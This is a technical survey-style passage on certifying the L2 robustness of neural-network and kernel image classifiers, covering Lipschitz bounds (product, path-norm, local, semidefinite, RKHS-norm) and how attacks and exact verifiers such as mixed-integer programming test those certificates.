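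The formula also works for ReLU if we set h_r = 1 when unit r can be on somewhere in the ball, l_r = 1 when it is on everywhere in the ball, and each to 0 otherwise. In the example with R = 2, x₁ stays between 1 and 5. The first unit is always on, so l_1 = h_1 = 1, and the second is always off, so l_2 = h_2 = 0. The coefficients are β_11 = β_22 = 1 and β_12 = β_21 = −1. Only the β_11 term is nonzero, so the bound is exactly 1. The certified radius is min{2, 2/1} = 2, which equals the true distance.

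If we increase R beyond 3, the ball crosses x₁ = 0 and either unit may be on. The highest slopes are then 1 and the lowest are 0, so the positive terms sum to 2 and the negative ones contribute nothing. The bound jumps to √2, which is too large because the calculation uses slope 1 for a unit in one pair and slope 0 for the same unit in another, and no single input could produce both.

The local bound never exceeds the path norm, even for a very large ball, because |β_rm| ≤ |a_r| ‖u_r‖₂ |a_m| ‖u_m‖₂. But it can exceed the product bound. For four ReLU units with output weights of 1 and input weight vectors of length 1 at angles of −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°, the true constant is 2.61, the product bound is 2.83, and the local bound for a very large ball is 2.87. Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the smaller.

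Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, an alternative for ReLU networks that is also from 2018. It bounds the gradient one input coordinate at a time. For each coordinate, it sums the contributions of the units that are certain to be on, then adds either all the positive or all the negative contributions of the units that may be on or off, whichever makes the total larger in absolute value. For |x₁| this gives the exact constant of 1 for a ball of any size. For the four units above it gives 2.96, because the two coordinates reach their maxima with different units on.

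The local bound takes more computation than the first two because it has to be recomputed for every image. With 1,024 units, the double sum has about a million terms. Repeating it for nine rival classes and ten steps of the binary search over R makes roughly 100 million terms per image, which a modern computer can easily handle.

### The semidefinite bound

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed LipSDP, a tighter global bound computed by solving a semidefinite program, which is a type of convex optimisation problem. The bound assumes only that the activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1.

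Suppose the input changes by Δx. The input to unit r changes by ⟨u_r, Δx⟩, and its output changes by some amount Δs_r, which has the same sign and is no larger. We can write this as one quadratic inequality:

Δs_r (⟨u_r, Δx⟩ − Δs_r) ≥ 0.

Now choose a multiplier λ_r ≥ 0 for each unit and look for a number ρ such that

(Σ_r a_r Δs_r)² + 2 Σ_r λ_r Δs_r (⟨u_r, Δx⟩ − Δs_r) ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖₂²

for all vectors Δx and Δs, including those that no activation function could produce. For a real network, the second sum on the left is never negative, so the squared change in the score difference is at most ρ‖Δx‖₂². Hence √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

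The condition says that a certain quadratic form is never positive, which is a matrix inequality. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, state it for one hidden layer as H ⪯ 0, with

```
      | −ρI    UᵀT    0  |
H  =  |  TU   −2T     a  |
      |  0     aᵀ    −1  |
```

Here T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, a is the column of output weights a_r, and H ⪯ 0 means that vᵀHv ≤ 0 for every vector v. For fixed weights, H is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest possible ρ is a convex program, which a solver can solve without getting stuck in a local minimum. A classifier with ten classes needs 45 of these programs, one for each pair of classes, and the resulting bounds hold for all images. Yin and Lesage-Landry also use the inequality during training, where the weights vary too.

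In the example, setting both multipliers and ρ to 1 reduces the left-hand side of the condition to 2tD − D², where t is the change in x₁ and D = Δs_1 − Δs_2. This is at most t² because (t − D)² ≥ 0, so √ρ = 1 is a valid bound. No smaller bound is valid because |x₁| has slope 1. The certified radius is 2, and finding it doesn't require choosing a ball.

The program always has a solution. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows this by giving every unit the same multiplier. If that multiplier is ‖a‖₂², the inequality holds with ρ = ‖a‖₂² ‖U‖², which is the square of the product bound. Optimising the multipliers can't increase ρ, so the semidefinite bound is never worse than the product bound. Rescaling the units as before doesn't affect the optimum, so the semidefinite bound is also never worse than the path norm.

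### How tight the semidefinite bound is

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, compare the semidefinite bound with their "formal Lipschitz constant". This is the length of the longest arrow that can be made by adding up a subset of the arrows, whether or not any input switches on exactly those units. They prove that for one hidden layer, the semidefinite bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. The radius it certifies is therefore at least about 80% of the radius that the formal constant would give. They also cite a proof that guaranteeing a smaller factor for the underlying matrix problem is NP-hard.

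The formal constant can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, two identical ReLU units with input weights of length 1 and output weights 1 and −1 cancel everywhere, so the true constant is 0. The formal constant is 1 because it includes the case where one unit is on and the other is off. The semidefinite bound is at least as large as the formal constant because its inequalities treat each unit separately.

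Fazlyab and colleagues tried to capture such dependencies with additional multipliers that couple pairs of units, but this version of the method is wrong. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with one input and two tanh units that together approximate a cosine. The network's steepest slope is close to 1, but with coupled multipliers the matrix inequality holds for arbitrarily small ρ. Both units have the same input weight, so any change in x changes their inputs equally. The coupled inequality wrongly implies that their outputs also change equally, even though the units have different offsets and are therefore steepest at different values of x.

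The multipliers must therefore form a diagonal matrix, as in Yin and Lesage-Landry's version. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their tightest variant gave bounds almost equal to a simple lower bound on the constant. But that variant used the invalid coupled multipliers, so the result does not show that the valid version is equally tight.

The main drawback of the valid version is how much computation it needs. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but much less scalable than multiplying norms. For an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, H has 1,809 rows and there are 1,025 unknowns. Solvers also work with finite precision, so one should check that the returned ρ and multipliers satisfy the inequality.

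Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, make this check at every layer and fall back on a closed formula if it fails. For one hidden layer with slopes between 0 and 1, their formula reduces to

ρ = ½ ‖U‖² aᵀ (I − UUᵀ / (2‖U‖²))⁻¹ a.

This bound needs no solver and is never worse than the product bound, but it improves on the product bound by at most a factor of √2. In the example it reaches that maximum, giving a constant of √2 and a certified radius of 1.41.

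The problem is harder in theory with a second hidden layer, because it is then NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor, according to *Parameterized Hardness*.

### What local bounds gain in practice

Hein and Andriushchenko measured the benefit of local bounds on their softplus networks, trained without data augmentation. They computed the certified radius of each test image with both the product bound and their local bound. The table gives the average ratio of the product-bound radius to the local-bound radius.

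| Regularisation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local bound gave larger average radii in all eight cases. The gain was smallest for the unregularised MNIST network and largest for the CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout. Among the MNIST networks, the one trained with Hein and Andriushchenko's own penalty on score gradients gained most, probably because the penalty applies only at the training points. It can flatten the scores around typical images but leave them steep elsewhere, and a global bound must also cover those steep regions.

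These ratios reflect both locality and the looseness of the product bound, which overestimates even the global constant. In the |x₁| example, the ratio at (3, 0) is 0.5, although the global and local constants are both 1. A comparison with the semidefinite bound would separate the two effects better, but that method appeared two years later.

Xu and Sivaranjani combine the two approaches. They work out a range for each unit's slope within the ball, just as the local bound does, and use it in the matrix inequality in place of the general range from 0 to 1. For a slope between l_r and h_r the constraint becomes

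(Δs_r − l_r ⟨u_r, Δx⟩)(h_r ⟨u_r, Δx⟩ − Δs_r) ≥ 0.

Narrower ranges provably never make the resulting bound worse. For deep networks, a sequence of small programs replaces the single large one, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. One test used a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product bound was about 3 × 10^10, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the local bound fell close to the gradient norm, the lowest value any valid bound could have.

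For trained networks the gain was more modest. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units to at least 98% accuracy, with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs. Its product bound was 236.43, so even a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of only 0.03. They then computed local bounds around 20 random images, in balls of radius 1/256 to 1/2. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the mean radius from the product bound. As in the 2017 comparison, only part of this gain comes from working locally, and the rest comes from replacing the product bound. The product bound also multiplies four spectral norms here, so there are more places where it can be loose than in a network with one hidden layer.

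## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a kernel classifier

For a kernel classifier, a global Lipschitz bound follows from a number that standard training already penalises, the RKHS norm. Write g = f_c − f_j for the difference between the predicted class's score and a rival's. It is itself a kernel sum,

g(x) = Σ_i b_i k(x_i, x) with b_i = a_ci − a_ji,

so its norm ‖g‖ follows from the coefficients b_i by the same double sum as before. As with the semidefinite bound, ten classes need 45 such numbers, which serve for every image.

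### From the norm to a radius

Fixing one argument of the kernel at x gives a function k(x, ·), which belongs to the RKHS. The map from x to this function is the feature map. The defining property of an RKHS, the reproducing property, is that an inner product with k(x, ·) evaluates a function at x:

g(x) = ⟨g, k(x, ·)⟩.

Subtracting the same equation for y and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

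|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖g‖ d(x, y), with d(x, y)² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y).

Here d is the feature distance, which is the RKHS distance between k(x, ·) and k(y, ·). Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this inequality as folklore and notes that it holds for inputs of any kind, even when no other distance is defined between them. For an L2 certificate, we still have to convert feature distance into L2 distance, and that step depends on the kernel.

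In this section the Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖₂²/(2σ²)), which is the earlier form with γ = 1/(2σ²). If x and y are a distance r apart, then

d(x, y)² = 2 − 2 exp(−r²/(2σ²)) ≤ r²/σ²,

because 1 − e^(−t) is never more than t. The Lipschitz constant of g is therefore at most ‖g‖/σ, and an input with margin m has a certified radius of σm/‖g‖. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, confirm that 1/σ is the exact Lipschitz constant of the feature map. No smaller multiple of the norm would be valid for every function in the space.

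We can get a slightly larger radius by skipping the last inequality. The decision is safe as long as ‖g‖ d(x, y) < m, and solving for r gives

r = σ √(−2 ln(1 − m²/(2‖g‖²))).

The gain over the simpler formula is small. Since k(x, ·) has norm 1, the reproducing property implies m ≤ ‖g‖, so this radius is at most 1.18σ and the simpler one is at most σ. When m is a tenth of ‖g‖, the two differ by about 0.1%.

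The functions k(x, ·) all have norm 1, so they lie on a sphere, and d measures the straight chord between two of them. Angles do a little better. The cosine of the angle between g and k(x, ·) is m/‖g‖, and g(y) stays positive as long as the angle between g and k(y, ·) is below 90°. This gives

r = σ √(−ln(1 − m²/‖g‖²)).

No larger radius follows from m, ‖g‖ and σ alone, because some function with the same norm and the same margin at x reaches zero at exactly this distance.

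For example, take σ = 1, two training points p = (1, 0) and q = (−1, 0), and g(x) = k(p, x) − k(q, x). The decision boundary is the vertical axis, at distance 1 from p. At p the margin is 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.865, and ‖g‖ = √(2 − 2e^(−2)) ≈ 1.315. The three formulas give certified radii of 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. The function g is steepest at the midpoint between p and q, where its slope is 2e^(−1/2) ≈ 1.21, so ‖g‖ overestimates the Lipschitz constant by only 8%.

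### When the norm is far too large

The norm adds up contributions from the whole input space, however far apart they are. Suppose 60,000 training points have coefficients of 1 or −1 and lie so far apart that their kernels don't overlap. Then g consists of isolated bumps and dips, each with a maximum slope of about 0.61/σ, so the steepest slope of g is also about 0.61/σ. But ‖g‖ is √60,000 ≈ 245, so the bound ‖g‖/σ is about 400 times the steepest slope. At a training point with margin 1, the bound certifies a radius of only 0.004σ.

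Trained classifiers presumably fall between these two examples. Fiedler lists as open questions how much larger such constants are than the best possible ones for typical functions, and how the gap depends on the kernel.

### The Laplacian kernel

The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖₂/ℓ), looks like a minor variation, but its RKHS norm bounds no Lipschitz constant at all. At distance r the feature distance satisfies

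d(x, y)² = 2 − 2 exp(−r/ℓ) ≤ 2r/ℓ,

so for small r it grows like √r. With ℓ = 1, two points 0.01 apart have a feature distance of 0.14, which is 14 times their L2 distance. At 0.0001 apart the ratio is 141, and it increases without limit as the points approach each other. For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 the ratio never exceeds 1.

Functions of norm 1 can be this steep. For two points p and q, dividing k(p, ·) − k(q, ·) by its own norm gives a function of norm 1 that changes by exactly their feature distance between p and q. If p and q are 0.0001 apart, the function's average slope between them is 141. Any Laplacian classifier with finitely many training points has a Lipschitz constant of at most Σ_i |b_i|/ℓ, but we can't determine how large it is from the classifier's norm.

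A certificate is still possible. Since |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖g‖ √(2r/ℓ), the decision can't change while

r < ℓm² / (2‖g‖²).

An inequality of this type, with a power of r below 1, is called a Hölder condition. The drawback is that the certified radius depends on the square of m/‖g‖. If m is a hundredth of ‖g‖, the radius is 0.01σ for the Gaussian kernel but only 0.00005ℓ for the Laplacian kernel. Using angles instead of chords gives r = −(ℓ/2) ln(1 − m²/‖g‖²), which is practically the same for such small ratios.

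Fiedler proves the general rule. If a kernel is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L, every function in its RKHS satisfies

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ √(2L) ‖g‖ √r.

The Laplacian kernel has L = 1/ℓ, which reproduces the bound above. (The printed corollary for this case omits the factor ‖g‖, but the theorem it comes from includes it.) The theorem also applies to the Gaussian kernel, which is Lipschitz too, but gives only this weaker square-root bound. The Gaussian kernel allows a stronger bound because it is smooth where the two inputs coincide, while the Laplacian kernel has a kink there.

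Reverdi and colleagues turn this observation into an exact criterion for continuous kernels that depend only on x − y. Any such kernel is an average of cosine waves,

k(x, y) = k(x, x) · E[cos⟨w, x − y⟩],

where w is a random vector of frequencies whose distribution depends on the kernel. High frequencies mean steep waves. The feature map is Lipschitz if and only if the average of ‖w‖₂² is finite, and its constant is then √(k(x, x) λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of w. Equivalently, the squared constant is the greatest curvature of the kernel at zero distance.

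For the Gaussian kernel, the frequencies have variance 1/σ² in every direction, so the constant is again 1/σ. For the Laplacian kernel, they follow a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite. The Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness ν, include the Laplacian at ν = 1/2 and approach the Gaussian as ν grows. By the criterion, a Matérn kernel has a finite constant only when ν > 1. For length scale ℓ, that constant is √(ν/(ν − 1))/ℓ, which is 1.73/ℓ for ν = 3/2 and 1.29/ℓ for ν = 5/2. A kernel rougher than the Gaussian can therefore still have a Lipschitz certificate, though with a somewhat larger constant.

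### Random features and very wide networks

Reverdi and colleagues also cover kernels that come from neural networks. In a one-hidden-layer network with infinitely many hidden units and fixed random input weights, training changes only the output weights. The network's possible score functions form an RKHS, and the norm of a function is the smallest root-mean-square size of the output weights that produce it. The kernel is the product of a unit's outputs at x and at y, averaged over the random units.

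Suppose each input weight is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation τ, and the offsets have a symmetric distribution. One could bound the feature map by finding a Lipschitz constant for each unit separately and taking the root mean square. With d inputs that gives τ√d, or 28τ for MNIST images. (Fiedler's theorem on such mixtures does not apply here, because it requires one constant that covers practically all units, and Gaussian weights can be arbitrarily large.) The layer-by-layer product bound gives τ. The exact constant for ReLU units is

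τ/√2.

It is smaller than τ because half of the units are off at any input. For the same margin and norm, the certified radius is therefore 41% larger than with the product bound and about 40 times as large as with the unit-by-unit bound.

A real network has finitely many units, and nobody has proved that the Lipschitz constant of its feature map approaches the infinite-width value as units are added. Reverdi and colleagues tested this numerically for Gaussian, Matérn and ReLU features, drawing 3,000 random feature maps at each width. For all three, the 90th percentile of the constant approached the infinite-width value as the width grew. However, their inputs were single numbers between −1 and 1, so the experiment does not show how many units an image classifier would need. For a finite network with random ReLU features, it is safer to treat it as an ordinary one-hidden-layer network and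 use the product bound or the semidefinite bound.

### The local bound

The example with 60,000 isolated bumps calls for a local bound, which can ignore training points far from x. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for the Gaussian kernel in their Proposition 2.1. It starts from the exact squared gradient norm at a point y:

‖∇g(y)‖₂² = (1/σ⁴) Σ_r Σ_s b_r b_s ⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ k(x_r, y) k(x_s, y).

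Consider one pair of training points, a distance D apart, and let t be the distance from y to their midpoint. A short calculation shows that both factors depend on y only through t:

⟨y − x_r, y − x_s⟩ = t² − D²/4,
k(x_r, y) k(x_s, y) = exp(−(t² + D²/4)/σ²).

If x is a distance h from the midpoint and y moves through the ball of radius R around x, then t ranges from max{h − R, 0} to h + R. This gives a smallest and a largest value for each factor. The proposition uses these values to bound the product of the two factors from above when b_r b_s is positive and from below when it is negative. Summing over all pairs, taking the square root and dividing by σ² gives a bound on the local Lipschitz constant L(R). Binary search then finds the best ball, as it does for networks.

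For the isolated bumps, this raises the certified radius at a training point from 0.004σ to σ, because the exponential factors make the contributions of the other 59,999 points negligible.

With overlapping kernels the local bound can be worse than the norm. In the example with p and q, it certifies a radius of 0.62 at p, compared with at least 0.66 from the norm. Part of the loss comes from multiplying the separate maxima of the two factors, since the first factor is largest at the far end of the range of t and the exponential is largest at the near end. The product depends only on t, so we can maximise it exactly. Its only peak for t > 0 is at t² = D²/4 + σ², so it's enough to check this point and the two ends of the range. This raises the radius from 0.62 to 0.76, slightly more than the best radius from the norm.

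The remaining loss is harder to remove. As in the local bound for networks, it comes from choosing the worst y separately for each pair, which discards much of the cancellation between pairs. For the earlier function with coefficients 100 and −100 on two training points of similarity 0.99, the margin at the first point is 1 and the decision boundary is 0.0709σ away. The norm certifies a radius of 0.0707σ, while the local bound certifies only 0.047σ, with or without the exact maximum for each pair. The loss may be far larger for a trained classifier, which has thousands of overlapping training points with coefficients of both signs.

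Hein and Andriushchenko call the bound "not very tight" for this reason. They suspect that this looseness explains why their kernel classifiers had weaker guarantees than their networks. As with networks, one can compute one radius from the local bound and another from the norm, and keep the larger.

The local bound also takes a lot of computation. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the double sum has 3.6 billion terms, half of which are duplicates by symmetry. Certifying one test image takes over 300 billion terms across all rival classes and search steps, more than 3,000 times as many as with the 1,024-unit network. Because of this, Hein and Andriushchenko computed the certificates only for their best parameter settings. The norm is also a sum of 3.6 billion terms, but it needs computing only once for each pair of classes, not for every image and R.

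### A bound from sampled gradients

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, wanted a global bound that was tighter than the norm and usable in training. They show that estimating the bound by taking the largest gradient norm over many random points can fail, using the function f(x) = ½⟨v, x⟩² on the unit ball. Its gradient is largest at the two points of the sphere in the directions v and −v. The chance that a random point lands near either of them shrinks exponentially with the dimension d, so the number of samples needed for an error of ε can grow like 1/ε^d.

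Their alternative uses the reproducing property again. For the Gaussian kernel, each partial derivative ∂_i g is itself a function in the RKHS, so

‖∇g(x)‖₂² = Σ_i ⟨∂_i g, k(x, ·)⟩² ≤ max over ‖φ‖ = 1 of Σ_i ⟨∂_i g, φ⟩².

The right-hand side is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A with entries A_ij = ⟨∂_i g, ∂_j g⟩. For MNIST images, A is 784 by 784. The square root of this eigenvalue bounds the Lipschitz constant of g. The bound is not exact, because φ ranges over all functions of norm 1, most of which are not of the form k(x, ·).

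To estimate A, Cranko and colleagues choose n sample points and compute the gradient of g at each. Let V be the matrix whose rows are these gradients and K the matrix of kernel values between the sample points. The estimate is

Ã = Vᵀ K⁻¹ V.

This is the Nyström approximation, which replaces each function ∂_i g with its projection onto the span of the kernels at the sample points. Projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the largest eigenvalue of Ã is never above that of A. The estimate can therefore be too low, and a certificate has to allow for this error to be valid.

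The Gaussian kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, one for each input value. Cranko and colleagues use this to compute the off-diagonal entries of A exactly and to estimate only the diagonal ones, from one-dimensional samples. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is at most L², then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest eigenvalue of A is at most L² + ε, provided that n is at least of the order of

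(1/ε²) log(d/δ),

times factors that depend on the kernel and grow slowly as ε shrinks. The dimension matters only through its logarithm, which is a great improvement on 1/ε^d. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

The hidden factors are enormous, however. Cranko and colleagues give explicit values for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. For a classifier on 784 inputs that averages kernel terms with coefficients of at most 1, their full formula requires more than a trillion samples to achieve an error of 0.1 with a failure probability of 1%. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof also covers only a modified kernel that repeats the Gaussian periodically, because the true Gaussian kernel violates one of the proof's assumptions.

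Even with enough samples, the result holds only with high probability. The probability is over the choice of sample points, which are the same for all images. If the choice is unlucky, the constant is too small, and every certificate computed from it may be wrong. In their experiments, Cranko and colleagues checked the trained classifier's constant with a local search for the steepest gradient, which, like the greedy search for networks, cannot provide a certificate.

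### Is it tighter than the norm?

Cranko and colleagues report that their eigenvalue bound is significantly tighter than the norm bound. They compared the two on 100 random functions, each a sum of 100 Gaussian kernels centred on MNIST images, with σ equal to the median distance between images. But for the norm bound they multiplied ‖g‖ by max{1/σ, 1}, when the exact factor is 1/σ. MNIST images are typically about 10 apart, so they multiplied by 1 instead of about 0.1, which made the norm bound roughly ten times too large.

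With the correct factor, the eigenvalue bound cannot win this comparison. For the Gaussian kernel, the matrix A has a closed form:

A = (‖g‖²/σ²) I − (1/σ⁴) Σ_r Σ_s b_r b_s k(x_r, x_s) (x_r − x_s)(x_r − x_s)ᵀ.

The differences between 100 images span at most 99 of the 784 dimensions. The second term is zero in any direction perpendicular to all of these differences, so ‖g‖²/σ² is an eigenvalue of A, and the largest eigenvalue is at least that. The eigenvalue bound is therefore at least ‖g‖/σ whenever there are no more training points than input dimensions.

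The eigenvalue bound can also be strictly worse than the norm bound. In the example with p and q, the largest eigenvalue is 2.81 and the resulting bound is 1.68, while the norm gives 1.315 and the true constant is 1.21. The certified radius at p therefore falls from 0.66 to 0.52.

The eigenvalue bound does better when the training points spread in every direction and neighbouring points have coefficients of the same sign. With one input dimension, σ = 1 and g = k(0, ·) + k(1, ·), the eigenvalue bound is 1.41, the norm bound is 1.79, and the true constant is 0.95. The eigenvalue bound could also do better on a full training set of 60,000 images in 784 dimensions, but the published comparison doesn't test this.

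The closed form also makes the sampling unnecessary for Gaussian kernels. With 60,000 images, computing A takes roughly three trillion multiplications for each pair of classes, but this is a one-off calculation, and the resulting bound holds with certainty.

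## Checking a certificate against attacks and tighter verifiers

A certified radius may be small because a perturbation of about that size changes the decision, or because the Lipschitz bound is loose and the smallest perturbation that does so is much larger. An attack distance helps distinguish these cases because it is an upper bound on the true distance.

The ratio of attack distance to certified radius summarises the gap. Suppose the certified radius is 0.1. If an attack finds a decision-changing perturbation of norm 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. The classifier is fragile at this input, and a better bound could add at most 0.02. If the best attack distance is 2, the ratio is 20, and it is unclear whether the bound is loose, the attack is weak, or both. A ratio below 1 means a bug or a rounding error.

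*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) reports results for two networks trained on MNIST with different penalties, each with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. The attack distance averaged 1.69 for both, but the certified radius averaged 0.69 for one and 0.35 for the other. Judging by the certificates alone, one would think the second network half as robust, but the average attack distances show no such difference.

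An average ratio can be misleading when the attack searches only up to a maximum distance. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a mean ratio of 3.41 for a regression task on MNIST, but this covers only 82 of 100 inputs. The search reached its limit on the other 18, so the mean leaves out the inputs that were hardest to attack. It is safer to report a median and to count each unfinished search as a ratio of at least the limit divided by the certified radius.

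### An attack that respects the pixel limits

Hein and Andriushchenko designed an attack that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For a rival class j, let m = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the margin and v = ∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x) its gradient. The attack replaces the scores with their linear approximations at x and solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to ⟨v, δ⟩ ≤ −m and 0 ≤ x_r + δ_r ≤ 1 for every pixel r.

This problem is convex and its solution has a simple form. Each pixel moves against the gradient, at a speed proportional to |v_r|, and stops if it reaches 0 or 1:

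δ_r(λ) = −λv_r, cut off at −x_r and 1 − x_r.

Only the step length λ is unknown. Pixel r stops moving at the threshold λ = x_r/v_r if v_r is positive and at λ = (1 − x_r)/|v_r| if v_r is negative. The algorithm sorts these thresholds and computes ⟨v, δ(λ)⟩ at each in turn, until the value is −m or lower. The same pixels are moving between the last two thresholds checked, so λ follows from a linear equation. Sorting dominates the running time and takes O(d log d) for d pixels. (The printed algorithm correctly stops at the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition, although the printed proof uses the largest.) The attack repeats this for every rival class and keeps the shortest δ.

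For a linear classifier, this δ is the exact answer. For any other classifier, the new image may fall short of the decision boundary or overshoot it, so the attack runs a binary search on the target m until the image lies on the boundary.

For example, take an image with two pixels, x = (0.2, 0.8), and the score difference

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.2 + 0.25 ReLU(0.5 − x₂).

The ReLU term is off at x, so the margin is 1 and v = (2, 1).

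- The thresholds are 0.2/2 = 0.1 for the first pixel and 0.8/1 = 0.8 for the second.
- At λ = 0.1, δ is (−0.2, −0.1) and ⟨v, δ⟩ = −0.5, which is not low enough. At λ = 0.8 the value is −1.2, which is.
- In between, only the second pixel moves. Solving −0.4 − λ = −1 gives λ = 0.6 and δ = (−0.2, −0.6).

The new image is (0, 0.2). The ReLU term is now active and g is 0.075, so the decision has not changed. A target of 1.2, the largest the pixel limits allow, leads to (0, 0), where g is −0.075 and the decision has changed. The midpoint, 1.1, leads to (0, 0.1), which happens to lie on the boundary, so the attack distance is √(0.2² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.73.

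The steepest slope of g is √5, so the certified radius is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the ratio is 1.6. The Lipschitz constant is exact here, and so is the attack, as a verifier will confirm below. The gap comes from the limits on pixel values. Without them, the nearest boundary point would be (−0.2, 0.6), at a distance of exactly 1/√5, but no pixel can have the value −0.2.

### Stronger attacks

This attack computes the gradient only at x, so it searches along a single path for each rival class. Stronger attacks recompute the gradient after every step. AutoAttack, still the usual test in 2026, combines these with a random search that uses only the scores. If the random search succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, the gradients are probably uninformative and attack distances based on them are too large. AutoAttack's standard test uses a fixed ε, so finding an attack distance requires repeating the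 test at several values of ε.

Even good attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a solver to find the true minimum on small networks and found that one strong attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of it. Croce and colleagues tested the same attack on a one-hidden-layer network for German traffic signs, where they knew the exact distance for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. The attack distance was at least 10% too large for 2,330 images and at least 20% too large for 1,145. The largest error was 235%, and an average over the test set can hide such failures.

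### Following the linear regions

If the gap stays wide after a strong attack, a tighter verifier may raise the lower end. For ReLU networks one can use the fact that the scores are linear wherever no unit switches on or off. Croce and colleagues compute two distances from x. The first, d_B, is the distance to the nearest point where a unit switches. In a one-hidden-layer network without offsets it is

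d_B = min over r of |⟨u_r, x⟩| / ‖u_r‖₂.

The second, d_D, is what the distance to the decision boundary would be if the scores stayed linear everywhere. It equals the smallest ratio of margin to gradient norm at x. If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Otherwise, d_B is a certified radius.

This takes little more computation than evaluating the network. However, the smaller of d_B and d_D never exceeds the radius from Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound, because that bound is exact in any ball where no unit switches. Unlike that bound, the test also proves, for some images, that the radius cannot be improved. For networks with one hidden layer and ordinary training, these images make up only 0.02% of the MNIST test set and 1.12% of the traffic signs. The near-complete result for traffic signs came from a network trained to have large linear regions.

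Certifying a radius larger than d_B requires checking the neighbouring regions too. In the two-pixel example, the ReLU term switches at x₂ = 0.5, so d_B is 0.3, and checking the first region alone certifies only that radius. Among valid images, the first region contains no point on the decision boundary, and the nearest such point in the second region is (0, 0.1). The true distance is therefore 0.73, the same as the attack distance. With 1,024 units, the number of regions within the radius can be very large, so this method works only for small radii or large regions.

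### Relaxing the network to a convex program

A second approach fixes ε and looks for a lower bound on g over the whole ball. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the image is certified at ε. Suppose the input z of a hidden unit ranges from l < 0 to h > 0 in the ball, so that the unit may be on or off. The relaxation lets its output y be any number that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

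These constraints describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph, and minimising g subject to them is a convex problem. In a one-hidden-layer network, a unit with a positive output weight a_r does not loosen the bound, because the minimisation pushes y down to the true ReLU value. Any looseness comes from units with negative weights, whose outputs can rise to the top edge of the triangle.

Fast versions of this idea, called bound propagation, do badly with L2 perturbations. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, explain that these methods enclose the ball of radius ε in a cube, whose corners are √d times as far from the centre. For MNIST images that is a factor of 28. A semidefinite relaxation avoids this by keeping track of how the units' values depend on one another. (It bounds the margin in one ball, whereas the semidefinite bound described earlier limits the Lipschitz constant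 for all inputs.)

Chiu and colleagues compared these methods on a small fully connected MNIST network trained to have a small product bound. The table shows certified accuracy at ε = 1 on 200 test images.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 29% | 0.02 s in total |
| Semidefinite bound | 30.5% | 62 s in total |
| Bound propagation | 1.5% | 1.2 s per image |
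| Linear relaxation | 9% | 75 s per image |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s per image |
| Branch and bound with cutting planes | 41% | 173 s per image |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 53% | about 0.3 hours per image |

A gradient attack left 54% of the images correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is 53% or 54%. The product bound failed to certify almost half of the robust images, and a better global constant hardly helped. It took about 18 minutes per image to prove that the network was much more robust than its Lipschitz certificates indicated.

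### Solving the problem exactly

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, remove the slack in the triangle with one extra variable b per unit, which must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hb and y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The constraints force y = 0 when b = 0 and y = z when b = 1. Letting b take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear relaxation again. Given enough time, the solver finds either a perturbation that changes the decision or a proof that none exists.

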